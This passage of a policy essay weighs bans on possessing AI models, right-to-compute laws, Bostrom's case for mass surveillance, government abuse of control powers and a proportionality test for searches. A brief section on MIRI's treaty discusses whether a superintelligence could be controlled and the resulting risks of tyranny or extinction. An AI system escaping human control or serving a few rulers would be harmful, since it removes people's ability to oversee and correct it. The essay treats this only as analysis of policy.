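Some American states are moving in the opposite direction. In 2025 Montana became the first to pass a "right to compute" law, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any state or local restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so a gaming graphics card and a file of model weights would qualify.

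The act lists some compelling interests, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and stopping data centers from becoming a nuisance to their neighbors. It also requires a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure such as a power plant. An earlier version would have required a way to shut the system down. Hacking and biological weapons aren't on the list of interests, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a judge would surely accept preventing an epidemic as compelling. Montana would then have to show that nothing milder than a ban on possession would work.

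The act gives owners little protection beyond that. It protects only lawful purposes, so lawyers could argue about whether keeping a model the state has banned is still lawful. A later legislature could amend it. Most importantly, it doesn't override federal law, so a national ban on models would still apply in Montana. Montana could make such a ban harder to enforce by refusing to help. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress can't order state officers to carry out a federal gun law, and the federal government has far too few agents to search many homes without local police.

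Other states' bills have made slower progress. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* explicitly mentions possessing AI, as well as using and developing it. It would bind local governments and state agencies but not the legislature, which could still ban an AI model. A committee approved an amended version in June 2026, but the full House hadn't passed it by August. New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill in March, but the Senate set it aside for further study in May and it didn't become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*. South Carolina and Virginia also considered bills. Most of these state bills resemble a model bill from ALEC, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states, according to *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*.

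Critics suspect that the laws are really meant to help companies. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* points out that they would make AI harder to regulate just as big corporations are building enormous data centers. That may well explain some of the support, but the same wording also protects a person with one graphics card. The movement is small so far. States passed 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, and *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) doesn't include a right to compute among the trends it describes.

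### Would only outlaws have models?

The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, argues that an American ban on open models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, because people around the world share published weights within minutes. MacCarthy replies, as with a ban on hosting, that most people won't use a model once it is available only illegally.

An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose 100,000 people in a country keep a dangerous model, and 100 of them would misuse it. A ban gets 95 percent of the harmless owners to delete their copies, but only half of the would-be criminals:

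harmless owners left = 99,900 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

would-be criminals left = 100 × 0.5 = 50

The share of owners who are dangerous rises from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent, as Peng would expect, but their number falls by half, which is what MacCarthy would hope for. Half as many criminals might mean half as many hacking break-ins, a real gain to weigh against the loss to 95,000 harmless people. For pandemics, if each would-be criminal has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63 percent to 39 percent, which is still far from safe.

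Legal threats can reduce illegal file sharing, but even a ban that almost everyone supports can fail to make the material scarce. In 2003, the American record industry began suing people who shared music files. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked more than 2,000 file sharers and found that sharing fell after the threats, though plenty of music remained available. The study measured what people offered to others, so some may have stopped sharing but kept downloading. Child pornography carries much heavier penalties and disgusts almost everyone, yet the Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of it in 2025. There would surely be more without the ban.

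Banning drugs raises their price because every dose has to be smuggled, but a model has to be smuggled only once, so banning it would instead add risk and inconvenience. A buyer on an underground forum can't easily tell whether the file contains malware, and nobody reputable will help if the model doesn't work. If the ban also kept new models from appearing, people who broke it would be stuck with old ones, and an old hacking model would gradually become less useful as defenses were updated.

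Defenders would lose more than attackers if they obeyed the ban and attackers didn't. Exemptions for security companies would help, but most software flaws are in products that nobody pays an expert to check, and volunteers who maintain free software might not qualify. That is a good reason to leave hacking models legal, or at least to make exemptions easy to get. The reason is much weaker for a model that can design pathogens, because few defenders need one.

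A narrower offense might keep much of the benefit. Many American states punish people for possessing burglary tools only if they intend to use them for a burglary. A similar law for AI would let police arrest someone who had a suitable model and had written about attacking a hospital, before any attack took place. Police couldn't use the law to remove models from people who meant no harm, and prosecutors would sometimes fail to prove intent, but people who kept a model to write code wouldn't have to delete it.

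## Preventing abuse of the powers and weighing the costs

Every control described so far would leave some copies of a dangerous model in private hands. If a single copy could help its owner kill millions of people, perhaps the government should watch everybody much more closely. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explored this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which is still the best case for intrusive control.

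### Bostrom's case for constant monitoring

Bostrom compares inventing technologies to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (good for people) or gray (a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were gray because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and a sheet of glass had been enough. Governments could have closed every physics department, but somebody would have guessed the secret or leaked it. Among billions of people there are always a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would blow up a city out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happens.

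Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of all people, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. The danger comes from three features of today's world. States can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom sees little hope of changing everyone's motives and thinks stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe, so the remaining options are much more effective policing and much stronger global governance.

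Why not settle for a ban that most people obey? In the earlier example, a ban that half of 100 would-be criminals obeyed cut the risk of a pandemic from 63 to 39 percent. Bostrom expects a much smaller benefit, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilization. It might take one person with an engineered disease or hundreds with bombs. If each power of ten is equally likely, halving the number of dangerous people lowers the probability of devastation by:

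log₁₀(2) ÷ 3 ≈ 10 percentage points, if the number needed lies between 1 and 1,000

log₁₀(2) ÷ 6 ≈ 5 percentage points, if it lies between 1 and 1,000,000

So against the worst dangers, a ban that half the criminals ignore does little, and only near-perfect enforcement would be enough.

Bostrom imagines a surveillance system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recording in real time and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, they would take less than 1 percent of world output. They would also solve the problem of encrypted drives, because the cameras could record what people type and what appears on their screens.

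Bostrom calls the hypothesis one reason in favor of more surveillance, but he leaves the overall balance open and doesn't recommend building this system. He warns that a despot could use it to prevent a rebellion, that a majority could force its views on everyone, and that people who feel permanently on the record might stop saying anything provocative. A government could build the system in advance and leave it switched off, but he calls that "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch it on. The argument for building it in advance is that nobody could set it up in the few days after a blogger posts instructions for mass murder. Building it carefully beforehand might also keep a government from building a worse one in a panic.

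*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That helps only if causing one requires hundreds of people rather than a single person. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says critics often misread Bostrom, who ties mass surveillance to a biological weapon so powerful that a single use could kill billions. Bostrom's paper makes a somewhat broader claim, but the commenter's version is a sensible standard for AI. An open model that breaks into browsers falls far short of that standard, because people can repair browsers.

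Even for biology, Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Someone who designs a pathogen with an AI model still has to produce it, and monitoring the companies that sell DNA is far less intrusive than monitoring everyone with a laptop.

### How governments could misuse the powers

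A government that decides who may have advanced AI can use that power against people it dislikes. In 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. Noble and McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, call this unconstitutional retaliation in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026). In August, a federal court in California found one such designation to be retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

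The June order that shut down Fable and Mythos came from the same administration. EFF doesn't claim to know whether it was another punishment or a clumsy safety measure, and without published standards nobody outside the government can tell. The order worried people who otherwise disagree about AI. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, two critics of AI regulation, warned that companies would delay new models if officials kept using export controls without explanation, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. In August, a group of senators who wanted more federal action on dangerous AI also raised concerns about process and transparency in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). EFF accepts that the risks of hacking may justify limited rules if they are even-handed and no more burdensome than necessary.

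The people with most to lose from a ban may live in other countries. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation trains activists to use AI. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026), he imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. Commercial services also usually require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which billions of people don't have. Activists have used AI to build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

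Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone aren't yet good enough to run the assistants activists need. A dissident who can find a machine to run large open models could therefore lose more from a ban on those than from a ban on small ones. The protections in American and European law wouldn't help her. An international ban on possession could even make her position worse by giving her government a respectable reason to search her computer.

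Restricting AI also concentrates it among those who already have it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats those risks as serious, warns that governments might respond with intense surveillance and try to reserve AI for a trusted minority. That minority would have its own interests. For example, the US National Security Agency found a flaw in Windows and kept it secret for spying, until other people obtained the agency's attack tool, EternalBlue, and used it themselves. EFF's Matthew Guariglia cited the case in testimony to a House subcommittee, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026). If only agencies and a few companies had the best hacking models, the public would depend on them to report the flaws they found.

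The technology companies that signed July's open letter argued that a few closed models could become single points of failure, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Bostrom uses almost the same phrase about a world government. But open models don't guarantee that power is spread widely. Gladstein reports that Nvidia has acquired Hugging Face, so the company that designs most AI chips now also owns the best-known site for downloading models.

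### Would an unrestricted race be worse?

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, such as centralizing AI infrastructure, monitoring training and tracking researchers. But they think the current AI race is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made, and it might be impossible to remove them. A halt would give everyone else time to build institutions that could keep such power in check. They add that not all of the treaty's powers would be new, since the United States already inspects nuclear sites, restricts some nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance.

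This reply assumes that someone will know how to make the first superintelligence obey, which MIRI's researchers mostly doubt. If they are right, the race ends in extinction rather than dictatorship. The argument about tyranny should therefore be strong mainly for people who expect companies to solve the control problem.

The treaty would also begin with the United States and China in charge. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, and people in most other countries would live under limits set by two governments they didn't elect. The American government's record isn't very reassuring either, since it has abused some of its existing surveillance powers.

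Nuclear controls are also an imperfect precedent for AI controls. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium and ignore what people do with the electricity. AI chips have far more uses. To know whether a data center is breaking the rules, inspectors have to learn something about what its customers are computing, and nobody has shown how to detect all the dangerous uses while keeping the others private. MIRI's plan reduces this problem by focusing mainly on large training runs. The problem would get much worse if governments also tried to control inference.

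A good case for a treaty as a whole doesn't justify every measure attached to it. Suppose AI has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, as Scher and colleagues say many experts believe, and a treaty would halve it. Someone who considers permanent tyranny exactly as bad as extinction should accept the treaty if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Now suppose the government wants to add home searches, which would lower the risk of extinction by another tenth of a percentage point. The same person should accept the searches only if they add less than a tenth of a point to the risk of tyranny, and a power to search homes for files would be very useful to a dictator.

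### Are chip rules like drug rules?

In his defense of Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander starts by observing that a regulation can do harm in two ways. It can make the regulated thing harder to get, or its enforcement can give the government new powers over everyone. The American ban on cocaine did both. It led to no-knock police raids, street searches and violent cartels abroad.

The registration and inspection rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax have been much gentler. Pharmacies enter every sale into a database that doctors in the state can read, yet a month's supply of Xanax costs $14. Doctors and patients put up with irritating forms and occasional shortages, but hardly anyone would call the result a dystopia. Alexander expects chip rules to work the same way. He guesses that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries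 for annoying regulation and raise prices by a few percent, less than the price of computing power falls in an ordinary year. He also points out that banks already know where people buy sandwiches and that OpenAI's staff read some customers' conversations. Plan A would require consumer AI services to keep no data, so their users might have more privacy than they do today.

Alexander is probably right about how burdensome the chip rules would be. But the prescription databases also show how people find new uses for a register. In 2013, a Utah detective investigating drug thefts from ambulances searched, without a warrant, the prescription records of all 480 employees of a fire department. Prosecutors charged two employees with offenses unrelated to the thefts and later dropped the cases. Utah then began requiring a warrant. A register of data centers contains little about private life, but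 a register of everyone who owns a gaming card would tempt investigators to do the same kind of search.

The comparison is also an argument against a ban on possession. To stop people from keeping a model at home, police would have to use informants, conduct raids and seize computers, much as they do for cocaine. Alexander's argument therefore supports controls on factories and data centers, which is all he uses it for, but not policing people's homes.

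Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would keep Plan A's ban on open weights but drop the duty to publish algorithms, and the events of 2026 make that worry seem justified. The US government restricted access to two closed models and began influencing who could use others, without making any company publish its methods. Restrictions are easier to adopt than a duty to publish because they suit officials who want control and can also suit the leading companies, which would lose their advantage if they had to publish. Lawmakers could make the ban end automatically if the duty to publish ends. A government could still keep the duty in law without enforcing it, so the law could also let rival companies and members of the public sue to enforce publication.

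### Safeguards and how they fail

A narrow definition is the first protection because it limits what officials may do without relying on trust in them. It works only if the public knows how officials interpret it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress let the FBI demand records "relevant to" a terrorism investigation. The government secretly convinced a special surveillance court that this covered the phone records of nearly every American. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the program, an appeals court rejected that interpretation. A law on AI models should therefore require the government to publish its interpretations and to add models to the banned list only through a public procedure.

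A judge must approve a warrant to search a home, but the judge hears only from the police. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. Police may also get around warrants by buying information. Guariglia wants Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it 219 to 199 in 2024, but it didn't become law. Without a rule like that, police might be able to buy a list of people who had visited a model hub.

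An independent auditor can check whether officials follow the rules if those officials can't dismiss the auditor. The United States has a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to review counterterrorism surveillance. In January 2025, President Trump removed three of its members, leaving it with too few to do its full job. An auditor of AI controls would need protection against dismissal, a guaranteed budget and someone able to examine a model. Otherwise the audit could become what Guariglia calls "rubber-stamping", when people approve a computer's conclusions without checking them. This is a real danger if software decides which models are derived from a banned one.

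Public logs let outsiders find abuses that an auditor misses. American courts already publish an annual report on the number of wiretaps that judges authorized, the crimes being investigated, and the arrests and convictions that followed. A similar report on AI could show how many homes police searched, how often they found a banned model, and how often anyone had planned to misuse it. If 95 searches in 100 found nothing, the public would know that the evidence behind them was poor. Guariglia warns that officials often hide such information by classifying too much or by treating a supplier's product as a trade secret. Publishing totals would reveal very little, so Congress could forbid agencies to withhold them.

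Bostrom puts more hope in requiring several independent parties to approve any use of a surveillance system. Each would see only the information it needs, with names removed where possible. Scher and colleagues also rely on control by several countries. Shared control works well only when the parties want different things, and Washington and Beijing might both accept a ban on a model popular with dissidents. Giving each party a veto can also let one coerce another. Under Plan A, either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in a data center at any time. This would stop a secret training run, but one country could also threaten to switch off the other's hospitals and banks during a trade dispute.

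Making the government pay for some of the harm it does might make officials more careful. American courts have been reluctant to award such compensation. In 2015, police in Colorado wrecked Leo Lech's house while trying to arrest a shoplifter who had hidden inside. An appeals court held that the Constitution didn't entitle Lech to payment. People who gave up legally bought bump stocks got nothing either. An AI law would have to promise payment explicitly, for example for chips the government takes, computers police keep for months, or business lost when a host wrongly removes a model. Even generous payments can't restore a person's privacy, and having to pay may not deter a rich government.

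Expiry dates often fail to end powers that are no longer needed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for decades. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions in its post-September 11 law to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Renewal is easy because nobody wants to be held responsible for the next attack. AI models become obsolete quickly, so a better option would be to end the ban on each model after two years unless the government shows a court that the model still lets people do more harm than they could without it. Most old hacking models would then become legal again, while a model that designs pathogens might stay banned for much longer.

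### A proportionality test for two measures

Judges in Europe, Canada and many other places decide whether a restriction on rights goes too far by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something milder would work about as well, and whether the benefit is worth the harm to people's rights. Scher and colleagues call their own measures proportionate to the risks, but this test gives different answers for different measures, such as requiring developers to test highly capable models before publishing the weights and letting police search homes for a listed model that helps people make pathogens.

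Preventing mass murder is a legitimate aim, so both rules pass the first step. A judge should still check that it is the real aim. A testing rule that officials designed to protect American companies from cheap Chinese competition would fail this step, no matter how dangerous the models were.

Both measures would also help somewhat. Tests would catch some dangerous models from domestic developers, though not from Moonshot. For the searches, take the earlier example again, in which 50 would-be criminals kept a model despite the ban and made up about 1 percent of its remaining owners. If police search 1,000 homes and find the model in half of them:

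1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 would-be criminals

That is a tenth of them, which is enough to pass this step.

The third step gives different results for mandatory tests and home searches. Voluntary tests are milder than mandatory ones, but a developer in a hurry can skip them, and punishment after release can't bring the weights back. For biological dangers, no milder rule seems to work. For hacking, staged release might be enough, so a judge could reject an outright refusal to allow release. Home searches have many milder alternatives. The government could monitor companies that make DNA, remove the model from hosts, or arrest people who have both the model and a plan to use it. Searching the homes of people who merely keep a file isn't necessary unless the government has tried these alternatives and they have failed. That would change if somebody could make a pathogen at home without buying anything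 suspicious.

If it did change, the judge would have to weigh the benefit against the harm. Testing costs a small number of developers some money and a delay, and people can still get every model that passes. The 1,000 searches would disturb 500 households where police found nothing and punish about 495 people who meant no harm. What the public gets in return depends on how likely each of the five would-be criminals was to succeed. Say that a successful attack would kill a million people:

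with a 1 percent chance each: 5 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 expected deaths prevented

with a chance of one in 10 million each: 5 × 0.0000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.5

Most people would accept the searches to prevent 50,000 deaths, but many wouldn't if the expected number prevented were only half a death. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but careful tests of how much the model adds to an amateur's abilities could narrow the range. Without those tests, a government can't show that the searches are justified.

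### What the public supports

Most Americans support the idea of AI safety rules. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults the same year, and 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it was proven safe and controllable.

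Gallup's result is the better evidence, because its question mentioned a drawback along with the benefit and Gallup doesn't campaign on the issue. But slower progress is a mild drawback that mostly affects companies. Neither result shows whether people would give up the right to run a model on their own computer, or let police search their home for one. A useful survey would describe the search and say how many innocent people it would affect before asking whether people support it.
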